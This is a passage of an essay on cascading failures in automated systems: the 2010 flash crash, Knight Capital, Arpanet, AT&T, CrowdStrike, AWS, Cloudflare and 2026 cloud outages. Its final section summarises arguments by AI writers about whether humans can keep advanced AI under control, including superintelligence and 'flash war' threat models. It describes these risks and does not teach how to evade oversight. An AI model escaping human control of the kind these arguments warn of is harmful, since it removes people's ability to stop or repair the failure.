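The exchange's rule paused trading for five seconds when no person had stepped in to do so. People had written the rule years earlier, so they exercised control in advance, as they did with Stuxnet's end date. It is uncertain how much the pause contributed to the recovery, because low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. But the same rule had paused the E-mini several times in similar conditions in the autumn of 2008, according to the regulators' preliminary report. Five seconds is too short for a manager to reach a decision but long enough for programs already set to buy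 at low prices, so the first buyers after the pause were probably programs.

Firms that paused their automated trading so that staff could check the data made matters worse in the share market. Each pause was prudent and kept the firm in control of its own risk, but so many firms paused at once that hardly anyone was left to buy. Firms' control of their own risk therefore weakened control of the market as a whole, and no one was responsible for the combined effect.

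Cancelling trades was an imperfect remedy. If a share traded at $40 at 2:40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $16 but not one at $16.50, so an investor whose stop-loss order sold at $20 lost half the value of the shares. The staff also found that uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled had discouraged some firms from buying during the crash, because a firm that bought at $10 and sold at $38 would have sold shares it did not own if its purchase was then cancelled.

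### How often prices break

The flash crash was unusually large, but smaller events are common. For their paper *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013), Neil Johnson, a physicist then at the University of Miami, and his colleagues searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011. They counted a crash or a spike if a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day. The number rose sharply for events shorter than about a second, roughly the time a person needs to notice a problem and react. Johnson and his colleagues inferred that markets behave differently at that speed, because only programs can trade that fast.

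The count of these events is more reliable than the inference drawn from it. A 0.8% movement in a $50 share is 40 cents, and one large order can cause it by using up every offer in a thinly traded share. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon traced about two-thirds of similar events to a type of order that American rules allow to sweep through all the offers on one exchange without looking for better prices elsewhere. On this account, the rules and the order type are mostly at fault, and the programs need not be interacting strangely. In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues used data that identified fast traders. They found that these traders usually dampened sudden movements in a single share by trading against them, but made things worse when many shares moved sharply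 at once.

Larger events have also continued. On 15 October 2014 the price of US government bonds, one of the most heavily traded investments in the world, jumped and fell back within about 12 minutes for no obvious reason. Kirilenko and his co-authors wrote in a summary for the London School of Economics that the flash crash had seemed an isolated event until then. In the early hours of 7 October 2016 the pound fell about 9% against the dollar and soon recovered most of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, investigated the fall and described it as the latest in a series of such events in fast electronic markets.

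### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost control of its own trading program, and for 45 minutes its staff could not find out why. The SEC's October 2013 order against the firm reconstructs the failure from Knight's internal records.

Knight had written new code to handle orders from small investors and had to install it on eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To activate the new code, Knight's programmers had reused a marker that had once activated Power Peg. When the market opened, seven servers processed marked orders correctly, while the eighth ran the old function.

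Power Peg divided a large order into small ones and sent them out until the large order was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares already traded to another part of the system, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. As a result, Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was complete. The server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute of the failure.

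Before trading began that morning, Knight's system had sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails were not designed as alarms, and nobody acted on them. When the faulty orders began, staff guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. Like engineers who repair the trigger of a metastable failure, Knight's staff wrongly acted on the cause that seemed most likely.

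Knight owned every machine involved and could have disconnected them all at once. But it had no written procedure for deciding to do so, and no automatic cutoff if its total holdings grew too large. It failed the stopping test because it took too long to stop the program. It also failed on recovery, because the exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the shares. Investors rescued Knight with $400 million within days, and a competitor took it over the following year.

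### How the new circuit breakers have worked

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. The people who wrote the rules expected a crash to take hours. In 2010 the first breaker required a 10% fall in the Dow, so the 9.16% fall on 6 May did not trigger it. Even a 10% fall would not have paused trading after 2:30 p.m.

Within two weeks of the flash crash, the SEC announced that the exchanges had proposed a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 whose price moved too sharply, and the rule took effect in June. From 2013 a stricter system called limit up-limit down replaced it. Exchanges reject trades outside a price band around the average of the previous five minutes, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A market-wide rule now pauses all trading for 15 minutes if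 the S&P 500 falls by 7%. This happened four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. On two of those days the market closed far below its level at the pause, as one would expect when investors are selling because of bad news rather than because of a feedback loop.

The first severe test of the price bands came on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy led to heavy selling at the opening. According to an SEC research note from that December, there were 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. The bands prevented a repeat of the one-cent trades of 2010. But about a fifth of all ETFs and similar funds fell by 20% or more at some point that day, compared with about one in twenty company shares. One fund that held the S&P 500 companies fell by about 26%, when those companies' shares were down about 6%.

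The pauses were part of the problem. Traders keep a fund's price in line by comparing it with the shares the fund holds, and they could not do so while many of those shares were paused or had not yet opened. The bands also slowed the recovery. If a fund worth $100 falls to $70 and can rise by at most 10% at each reopening, it needs four five-minute pauses, or 20 minutes, to recover (to $77, $85, $93 and then $100). Investors whose stop-loss orders sold at the bottom were generally left with their losses, because trades inside the bands were valid. The exchanges later changed how they reopen paused shares.

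A pause in one market can also damage another. The Bank for International Settlements found that when the pound fell in 2016, an automatic pause in currency futures trading probably worsened the fall elsewhere, because some dealers' programs relied on futures prices and stopped trading without them. The pausing system can itself fail. On 3 June 2024 a software fault in the service that publishes the price bands led the New York Stock Exchange to pause trading in dozens of shares. The most expensive shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, appeared to lose more than 99% of their value, and the exchange cancelled the trades made at the wrong prices.

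### Citigroup and the cases since

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. He typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order for $444 billion. He overrode a pop-up window that listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The bank's automatic limits blocked $255 billion of the order, and the other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it gradually over the day. Britain's two financial regulators, which fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024, published these details.

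The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices dropped across Europe. The main Swedish index fell by as much as 8%. As in 2010, the program followed its instructions, but this time the trader both made the mistake and stopped it. Automatic limits had already blocked over half the order before any shares were sold, which was more than he stopped by cancelling. The Stockholm exchange let the trades stand, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

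On 7 April 2025, American shares were falling because of President Trump's new import tariffs when a false report that he was considering a 90-day pause spread on social media and then on television. The S&P 500 went from a loss of more than 4% to a gain of more than 3% within minutes, then fell back when the White House denied the report. The case is weak evidence about automation because nobody has published records that separate the programs' trades from people's, although few people could have read the report and traded on it in the first seconds.

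The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 was more clearly automatic. Many people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money, and the exchange's software sells their holdings without asking when their value falls too close to the amount of the loan. These sales lower the price, which brings more borrowers to their limit. Prices fell that day after Trump threatened China with an additional 100% tariff. Exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions in 24 hours, according to the data company CoinGlass. The true total may be higher, since some exchanges report only part of these closures.

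One digital currency meant to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, while it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance's software valued customers' collateral at the price on its own market, so it sold the holdings of people whose collateral was still sound. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. The forced sales were designed to protect lenders, and each exchange could have halted its own. But cryptocurrency trades around the clock on exchanges in many countries, and no rule or authority could have paused them all.

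## Software outages that spread from one fault to many systems

Some networks, unlike the cryptocurrency market, have a single operator from end to end. Failures have cascaded through these networks too, without an attacker or a self-copying program.

### The Arpanet, October 1980

On 27 October 1980 the Arpanet was unusable for several hours. In *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (1981), Eric Rosen of Bolt Beranek and Newman, the firm that ran the network, traced the failure to three versions of a single message.

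The network's traffic passed through small, mostly unattended computers called IMPs. At least once a minute, each IMP sent its neighbours an update on the state of its connections. They passed it on to their own neighbours, and within about a tenth of a second nearly every IMP had it. Each update carried a number from 0 to 63, and the count returned to 0 after 63. An IMP accepted an update only if it was newer than the last one from the same source. An update counted as newer if its number was 1 to 31 steps ahead in this repeating count. If the two numbers were exactly 32 apart, the larger one counted as newer.

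On 27 October the three versions were numbered 8, 40 and 44. Under the rule, 44 was newer than 40, because it was four steps ahead. The number 40 was newer than 8, because they were exactly 32 steps apart and 40 is larger. And 8 was newer than 44, because counting from 44 past 63 to 8 takes 28 steps. An IMP that held 44 therefore accepted 8, then 40, then 44 again, and each time it sent the update to all its neighbours. The IMPs spent most of their time processing these updates and could no longer keep their connections open.

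Computers store these numbers as six binary digits, or bits. The number 44 is 101100, and if one of its 1s turns into a 0, it can become 101000, which is 40. Losing another 1 can turn 40 into 001000, which is 8. Rosen concluded that a faulty IMP had probably dropped bits from its memory while resending an old update. The IMPs checked messages for such errors in transit but not in memory, because the engineers had thought constant checking would take too much computing for a problem likely to arise about once a year. They had also turned off the hardware's own check for dropped bits, because most of its alarms were false and each one halted an IMP until somebody restarted it in person.

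Restarting a single IMP did not help, because its neighbours sent it the bad updates again. Restarting all of them at once would have ended the problem immediately, but the engineers could control distant IMPs only through the network that had failed. Within an hour they worked out a patch that made every IMP ignore updates from the source of the three versions, an IMP that was switched off anyway. Sending the patch to all the IMPs took several hours, instead of the usual few minutes.

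Rosen's permanent repair was to stop treating the larger of two numbers as newer when they were exactly 32 apart, so that 40 no longer replaced 8 and the cycle could not form. He did not think this was enough, because a hardware fault had got around the engineers' careful limit on how many updates an IMP could produce. He wanted an alarm that would detect any program using too much of an IMP's capacity and put the machine into a state in which operators could reload it remotely.

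### AT&T, January 1990

On the afternoon of 15 January 1990, equipment attached to one of AT&T's long-distance switches in New York developed a fault. The switch reset the equipment as designed, which took four to six seconds, according to an AT&T director quoted from a trade magazine in *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990). During the reset, the switch signalled to the other switches that it could not take calls. Afterwards it began sending out the calls that had been waiting.

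The first of these calls caused each neighbouring switch to mark the New York switch as working again. If a second call arrived while the neighbour was still updating its records, an error in the neighbour's software damaged its data, and it had to reset as well. When it recovered, it sent out its own waiting calls in quick succession, which caused more switches to reset.

AT&T had installed the faulty software on all 114 switches the month before to process certain messages faster. *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a case study of the failure, traces the error to one misplaced instruction, which testers had missed. It made the program jump out of a larger block of code than the programmer had intended. The failure blocked more than 50 million calls in nine hours. Sims (1990), in *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*, reports that about half of all calls failed and that the network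 was working normally again from 11.30 p.m.

In the terms used for worms, R stayed at about one or more for most of those nine hours, because each failing switch kept causing others to fail. R would have been lower with fewer calls, because two messages would have arrived close together less often. The drop in calls late in the evening may therefore have helped end the failure.

AT&T's switches could take over one another's work, but this gave little protection because they all ran the same faulty program. Resetting was a sensible response for any one switch, but it caused harm when many switches did it at once. Similarly, the trading firms that paused their programs in the flash crash caused harm because many of them paused at the same time.

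### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for attacks. Its sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, and starts early in the boot process to catch malicious software that does the same. An error in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

The company updated the sensor in two ways. It released new versions of the code in stages, first to its own staff, then to volunteers, then to everybody, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files that described suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. These files went to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to run older versions of the code.

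In February 2024 CrowdStrike added to its sensor a way to inspect how programs on one computer communicate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm while configuration files accepted any value for the 21st input, because the sensor did not need to read it. On 19 July a new file required a particular value, so the sensor read past the end of its list, found an invalid memory address, and crashed Windows.

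CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the mismatch:

- The automated tests of the new feature used 12 cases, and all of them accepted any value for the 21st input.
- The program that checked each new file assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs, so it approved the faulty one.
- A stress test in March used a specially written file, and CrowdStrike did not repeat the test for later files.

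Four earlier files of the same kind had also worked, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists their success among the reasons for releasing the new file. But none of the four had used the 21st input, so their success was not evidence about the part that failed.

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The Code Red worm took almost 14 hours to infect about 359,000 machines. A worm has to find vulnerable machines, whereas CrowdStrike already had a connection to every customer.

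CrowdStrike withdrew the file quickly, but this protected only machines that had not yet received it. The others had already saved it to disk, and the sensor loaded it each time they started. Many crashed again before they could download the corrected version, so CrowdStrike could not fix them remotely and its customers had to repair them.

### Repairing the machines by hand

*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the repair at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. ECU Health recorded 8,647 crashes, equal to about 60% of its 14,500 computers and other devices. Most of the affected devices recovered when somebody restarted them after CrowdStrike had corrected the file, probably because they downloaded the correction before crashing. The other 729 needed a technician to start them in a restricted mode, delete the faulty file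 and restart them. Sometimes the technician first had to enter a long key to unlock the encrypted disk.

ECU Health got most devices working within 24 hours. Some of the servers that ran its patient records program also crashed, but they loaded a clean copy of their software at every restart, so restarting them fixed the problem once the corrected file was available. The timing also helped. The crash came just after midnight local time, when few staff were using the records, and many of the servers were idle and did not crash. The first reports came in at 1.30 a.m., but staff did not reach the senior manager on call until 3.40. This account of the repair comes from staff who were assessing their own response.

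Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, regularly tested from outside whether hospitals' Internet services responded. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 related to patient care, such as access to scans. About 58% of the affected services recovered within six hours, while 8% were down for more than two days. Some hospital systems are down on any day, so a few may have failed for other reasons, but one of the two tests found 128 failures on 19 July, compared with about six on a usual day. The tests could not show whether staff found ways around the failures or whether any patients were harmed.

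CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, compared with the week before the update. These percentages include sensors that never crashed. If 60% of sensors had crashed, as at ECU Health, a 3% shortfall would mean that one in 20 crashed machines was still out of use after almost six days.

The usual estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), published five days after the event. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages. The estimate covers direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, so it leaves out smaller firms, public services and every other country. The average loss of $44 million per company would total $22 billion across all 500, so it must apply to only about 123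 companies, presumably those the outage affected.

The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* breaks the losses down by sector, with $1.94 billion for healthcare, $1.15 billion for finance and $0.86 billion for airlines. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of the total, or at most about $1.1 billion. CyberCube put insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. These estimates come from models rather than sums of reported losses, but they agree on the order of magnitude, and the worldwide total was almost certainly higher than $5.4 billion.

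### Amazon and Cloudflare, 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, customers of its data centres in Northern Virginia lost access to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which turns names into the network addresses of servers. AWS changes these addresses so often that it automates the work. One program writes lists of addresses, called plans, and three others, called Enactors, apply them. The Enactors work independently so that the system keeps working if one fails.

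AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how two Enactors deleted the addresses.

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Enactor B put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones.
3. A, whose check was by now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one.
4. B deleted A's plan because it was so old, and every address for DynamoDB disappeared.

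The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could change, so people had to repair them. Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2.25 a.m., after two hours and 37 minutes.

Customers' problems continued for another 12 hours. The software that manages AWS's rented servers must regularly renew a lease on every physical machine, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When it came back, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out and rejoined the queue. The queue kept the failure going after its trigger was gone, which made it a metastable failure. AWS had no established procedure for it. After several attempts at a fix, engineers limited the incoming work at 4.14 a.m. and restarted some of the machines running the software. This emptied the queue, and all the leases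 were back by 5.28.

The late renewals then produced a backlog of network settings, and new servers started before their settings arrived. An automatic system tested these servers, found some unreachable, and withdrew healthy capacity. Engineers had to switch this safeguard off at 9.36 a.m. so that customers could use the capacity. Afterwards AWS turned off the software that managed DynamoDB's addresses worldwide until it could fix the fault.

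A month later, Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019. As Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day, engineers changed access permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC on 18 November. A program used that database to list features for telling people from bots, and after the change it listed many of them more than once. Cloudflare sent the longer list to every machine in its network. The software that handled the traffic had room for 200 features and failed when it received more. Cloudflare wrote that the file had doubled in size, but the list normally had about 60 features, so it must have more than tripled to pass the limit.

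Engineers had updated only part of the database, and the program wrote a new list every five minutes, sometimes from the old part and sometimes from the new. The network kept recovering and failing, which made the problem look like an attack. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on another company's equipment, happened to fail at the same time, which added to the suspicion. An automated test had detected the problem three minutes after it began, but engineers needed more than two hours to identify the file. They stopped new copies at 14:24 and had an earlier version in place worldwide by 14:30. Knight Capital's staff had also lost time to a wrong guess about the cause, but the wrong guess at Cloudflare did not spread the fault further.

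Most customers could not log in to change their settings during the outage, because the login page used a Cloudflare service that had also failed. Once they could log in again, so many people tried at once that the page was overloaded for another 50 minutes.

### Repair tools that fail with the system

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 is a purer case of this dependence. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, described it the next day in *More details about the October 4 outage*. During routine maintenance, engineers ran a command meant to measure capacity on the network linking Facebook's data centres, and it disconnected all of them. The company had a program to block dangerous commands, but a bug let this one through.

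Facebook's DNS servers were set to withdraw from the Internet if they lost contact with the data centres, which normally indicated a fault at one site. In this outage they all lost contact and withdrew. Nobody could reach Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp for about six hours, although the DNS servers still worked.

The engineers could not connect to the equipment remotely because both the ordinary network and the separate emergency network had failed. The loss of DNS had also disabled many of their internal tools. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down and the equipment was designed to be hard to alter even in person. The company had practised recovering from the loss of a whole region but had never simulated losing the entire network. Janardhan thought that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

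On 8 July 2022 more than 12 million customers of the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost service for about a day. A Xona Partners report for Canada's telecoms regulator found that staff had removed a filter during an upgrade, and the resulting flood of routing information crashed the company's central routers. The staff's remote access ran through those routers, so they could not read the error logs and took about 14 hours to find the cause. Many also could not phone one another because they used Rogers phones.

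The Xona report also found that Rogers had rated the first step of the upgrade as high risk. Rogers rated the sixth of the seven steps, the one that failed, as low risk because the earlier steps had gone well. CrowdStrike reasoned the same way from its four earlier files, but past successes are evidence about the next step only if that step is similar.

### The outages of autumn 2026

Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed on 12 November 2026 and were disrupted for most of a day. The monitoring company Kentik saw traffic begin to recover after about 18 hours (cited in Jolyen, *Microsoft Restores Services After Global Outage Disrupts Outlook, Teams and Copilot*, 2026). CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 24 hours, with problems in 74 countries and territories.

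Microsoft initially said that a network change had exposed a fault from an earlier capacity upgrade. Newsbricks' *Microsoft Reveals Reason Behind Global Outlook &Teams Outage* adds that the fault affected the software that checks whether servers are healthy. Groups of servers dropped out, and their traffic overloaded the rest. Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026) reports that when engineers brought servers back, some failed again under the returning traffic, so Microsoft restored them gradually.

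By 20 November CityNews was reporting a different list of causes, including a hidden Windows defect and a surge of Teams traffic. The two accounts could describe parts of one chain of events, but Microsoft's full report was still pending on 16 November, so the cause is less certain here than in the other cases. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI agents.

Some British police forces could not receive online crime reports. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites an estimate of $300 million to $500 million in insured losses. Realitatea Financiară's *Microsoft își cere scuze pentru pana globală* (2026) cites a Michigan research institute's estimate of almost $7 billion in losses for the whole economy. Both estimates could be right if insurance covers only a small part of the loss, as it did after the CrowdStrike failure.

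Three other failures came within four weeks of Microsoft's. On 20 October a power fault at a Google data centre in London disrupted British banking apps. On 13 November a router replacement led American aviation authorities to halt departures nationwide, for longer than at any time in 25 years, according to CityNews. Three days later a hardware fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments at several banks. Nothing published so far connects them. Several large outages happen every year, so some will fall close together by chance.

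### How often outages happen, and why

In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Haryadi Gunawi and colleagues used 1,247 news stories and company reports to study a larger sample of 597 outages at 32 Internet services from 2009 to 2015. Most reports did not give a cause. Among the causes given, software upgrades were the most common at about 16%, followed by network faults and bugs at about 15% each, configuration mistakes at about 10%, and attacks at about 5%. Almost a third of the services were down for more than 1% of their worst year, or about 88 hours.

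Gunawi and colleagues studied why services with spare equipment still fail. They concluded that the spares help only if the system detects the failure, switches over correctly and has a backup that works, and that each of these steps can contain a fault. AWS's three Enactors and AT&T's identical switches fit that finding. The sample depends on which outages reached the news, so it is better evidence of causes than of frequency.

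The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, surveys their operators every year. In its *Annual Outage Analysis 2025*, 53% of operators reported an outage in the previous three years, down from 78% in 2020, and only 9% of the outages in 2024 were serious or severe. Power failures were the leading cause of outages with a significant impact, and IT and network problems accounted for 23%. But the survey covers buildings and their equipment, so it may not include an outage in which a bad file brings down a worldwide service while every data centre keeps running.

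Major outages at the big cloud companies appear to have become more frequent. Financial Express cites a tracker, run by the software company Control Plane, that lists 62 major outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare since January 2020. Eighteen of them occurred in 2026, before 10 November, compared with 44 in the previous six years, or about seven a year. Some of the rise may come from more thorough recording of recent events. The three Azure outages that Financial Express lists for 2026 lasted between 12 and 22 hours.

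AWS publishes reports only on its most serious failures. Its list had 18 entries from April 2011 to October 2025, with eight in the first five years and five in each of the next two five-year periods. AWS grew enormously over that time, so if it applied the same standard throughout, the number of serious failures fell steeply relative to its size. At least 11 of the 18 were in Northern Virginia. Equipment has probably become more reliable, but far more organisations now depend on each service, so a single failure can affect more people.

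### What staged release, rollback and separate access can do

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small share of machines and waits before sending it to more. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the machines that the file eventually crashed, and had noticed the crashes before continuing, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The crashes would have been easy to notice if somebody was monitoring the machines, because a crashed computer stops responding.

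The best measurement comes from *Gandalf* (Li et al., 2020), which describes a program that Microsoft uses to monitor releases across Azure and stop those it identifies as causing trouble. Over 18 months, about 92% of the releases it stopped in one part of Azure were faulty, and no bad release there caused a major outage. In the other part, about 95% of the releases it stopped were faulty, and it missed 0.2% of the bad ones. Most of Li's co-authors worked for Microsoft, and they could not run Azure without the program for comparison, but people watching dashboards would probably do much worse.

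Releasing software in stages catches only faults that appear during the release. AT&T's switches ran their faulty program for about a month before the timing of two messages triggered the fault. Google had a similar failure on 12 June 2025. It had released new code, region by region, for checking customers' usage limits, but nothing in the release made that code run. Two weeks later somebody changed a policy and left some fields blank. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the code crashed everywhere. Like CrowdStrike, Google had staged the release of its code but not of the data that activated it.

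Google's engineers found the cause within about ten minutes and used a switch built into the code to turn the check off everywhere within 40 minutes. But in the largest region, the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, and recovery took nearly three hours.

| Outage | Time until the fault was removed | Time until service had mostly or fully returned |
|---|---|---|
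| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | almost six days for 97% of sensors |
| Google, June 2025 | about 40 minutes | nearly 3 hours in the largest region |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | about 3 hours | 5 hours 38 minutes |

Rollback, or returning to the last working version, shortens the first of these times far more than the second. It works best when the operator can still reach the machines and has the old version available. Cloudflare had its old file in place worldwide 53 minutes after engineers identified the faulty one, and six minutes after they finished testing the old one. Rollback also depends on recognising the cause, which took Cloudflare most of the three hours. Automatic rollback avoids this delay when a failure directly follows a release, but the software may undo the wrong change or, like the AWS safeguard,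 withdraw working machines.

Security companies have a reason to avoid staged releases, which leave customers exposed for longer. Cloudflare refreshed its list every few minutes to keep up with attackers. The Slammer worm infected most of its targets in ten minutes, too fast for any staged release to keep up. For most updates, though, an hour's delay would do little harm. After July 2024, CrowdStrike began releasing its files in stages and let customers choose when to receive them.

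A stop mechanism can itself cause an outage. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, describes another Cloudflare failure on 5 December 2025. While responding to a newly discovered flaw in widely used web software, Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool. They had never applied the switch to the type of rule involved, and it triggered an old bug that made about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic fail for roughly 25 minutes. The switch used a system that applied changes to the whole network within seconds instead of in stages.

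There is less evidence about separate recovery access, since companies seldom report outages that it kept short. The failures mainly show how its absence prolongs an outage. The Arpanet's engineers had a fix within an hour but took several more to deliver it, and Rogers took 14 hours to find a cause that its engineers would probably have found much sooner with access to its logs. Rogers has since moved its management network onto separate equipment. In 2025, Microsoft introduced a Windows feature that lets a computer that repeatedly fails to start connect to the Internet from a small recovery system and download a repair. It would have removed much of the manual work of July 2024, provided the crashed machines could get online.

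Facebook had an emergency network, but it failed too. An emergency network is useful only if it shares nothing with the main one, and engineers can be sure of that only by switching the main one off, which few companies are willing to do. It also gives attackers another way in, so each company has to weigh faster recovery against a greater risk of intrusion.

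## What the record implies for advanced AI

Engineers study worms and outages to prevent more of them. Writers on AI have used some of the same cases to argue about machines that don't exist yet, and they disagree about what the cases prove.

### How writers on AI have used the cases

In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that would outthink people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gave a two-page account of the flash crash. He called it a digression, because the trading programs were not particularly intelligent and the threat they posed was "fundamentally different" from the one he feared. He still concluded that simple programs can interact in ways nobody expects, and that a program will keep following an instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, even if competent people wrote the instruction. In this case, the assumption was that high trading volume means plenty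 of willing buyers, which is usually true. He also noted that automation helped end the crash, because the exchange had a rule that paused trading without waiting for a person to decide.

Bostrom took the pause as support for automatic safeguards installed beforehand, as opposed to supervision while a machine runs. The case supports him only in part, because the exchange's rule may not have caused the recovery and it dealt with a danger that the exchange already understood. Such a rule is much harder to write for a machine whose behaviour nobody can list in advance.

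Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, drew on a wider range of cases in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. He argued from experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems that it is most reasonable to expect accidents, unforeseen interactions and sabotage when armed forces adopt complex and opaque new technologies. He did not think that giving a human operator the final say would prevent them. According to Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), he warned that by the time a decision reaches the operator it is probably too late, so designers have to build in safeguards from the start. Wiener made a similar argument about the driver who brakes too late.

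Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, extends the idea of a flash crash to war in *Army of None* (2018). In a "flash war", two countries' autonomous weapons would react to each other faster than their commanders could follow. An exchange can pause trading and cancel the worst trades afterwards, but nobody can pause a war from outside or cancel a missile strike. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that the remedies used in the 2010 flash crash would work in battle. It is weaker evidence about how likely a flash war is, because none has happened.

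Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, drew a more optimistic lesson from the same crash. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They cite the flash crash as a case in which regulators responded to a new danger with new curbs, such as circuit breakers. They also cite the Windows worms of the 2000s to show the danger of everybody depending on the same software, and argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would create a similar weakness. Their analysis excludes military AI, so it does not cover Scharre's flash war.

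Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached the opposite conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare controlling a superintelligent AI to launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers. Engineers cannot reach a probe after launch, a reactor can run away faster than its operators respond, and an attacker looks for the one case that a program's designers overlooked. They mainly argue that people can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everybody, but the methods have to work on AI strong enough to do so. On this view, even a long series of repaired failures doesn't show that the methods will work on the stronger AI, because the failures occurred in systems too weak to kill everybody.

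Shorter essays often get the cases slightly wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat Yet* (2015), an essay that OODA Loop republished under that title, attributes flash crashes to minor bugs, but nobody has found a bug behind the 2010 crash, in which the programs followed their instructions. A contributor to Edge presents Knight Capital's failure as a preview of autonomous software and writes that the firm had switched on a new trading program, but the losses began with old code. Both essays are still right that a program can do great damage without being intelligent.

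### What the failures have cost

The claim that humans control computing by default depends on the harm having been limited and repaired. The estimated losses can be compared with world output, using World Bank figures for the earlier years and about $124 trillion for 2026.

| Failure | Estimated loss | Share of that year's world output | Time the world takes to produce as much |
|---|---|---|---|
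| Morris worm, 1988 | at most $10 million | 0.00005% | 16 seconds |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | $460 million | 0.0006% | 3 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | 0.012% | about an hour |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion, large American companies only | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | almost $7 billion | 0.006% | 30 minutes |

The losses add up to about $23 billion. The list leaves out many worms and outages, and several of the estimates are poor. But if the true total for such failures since 1988 were 50 times as large, it would be about $1.1 trillion, or less than 1% of what the world produces in a year. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Bostrom mentions that the flash crash briefly wiped a trillion dollars off share prices, but that was a change in market value that mostly reversed within half an hour, so it should not be added to these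 losses.

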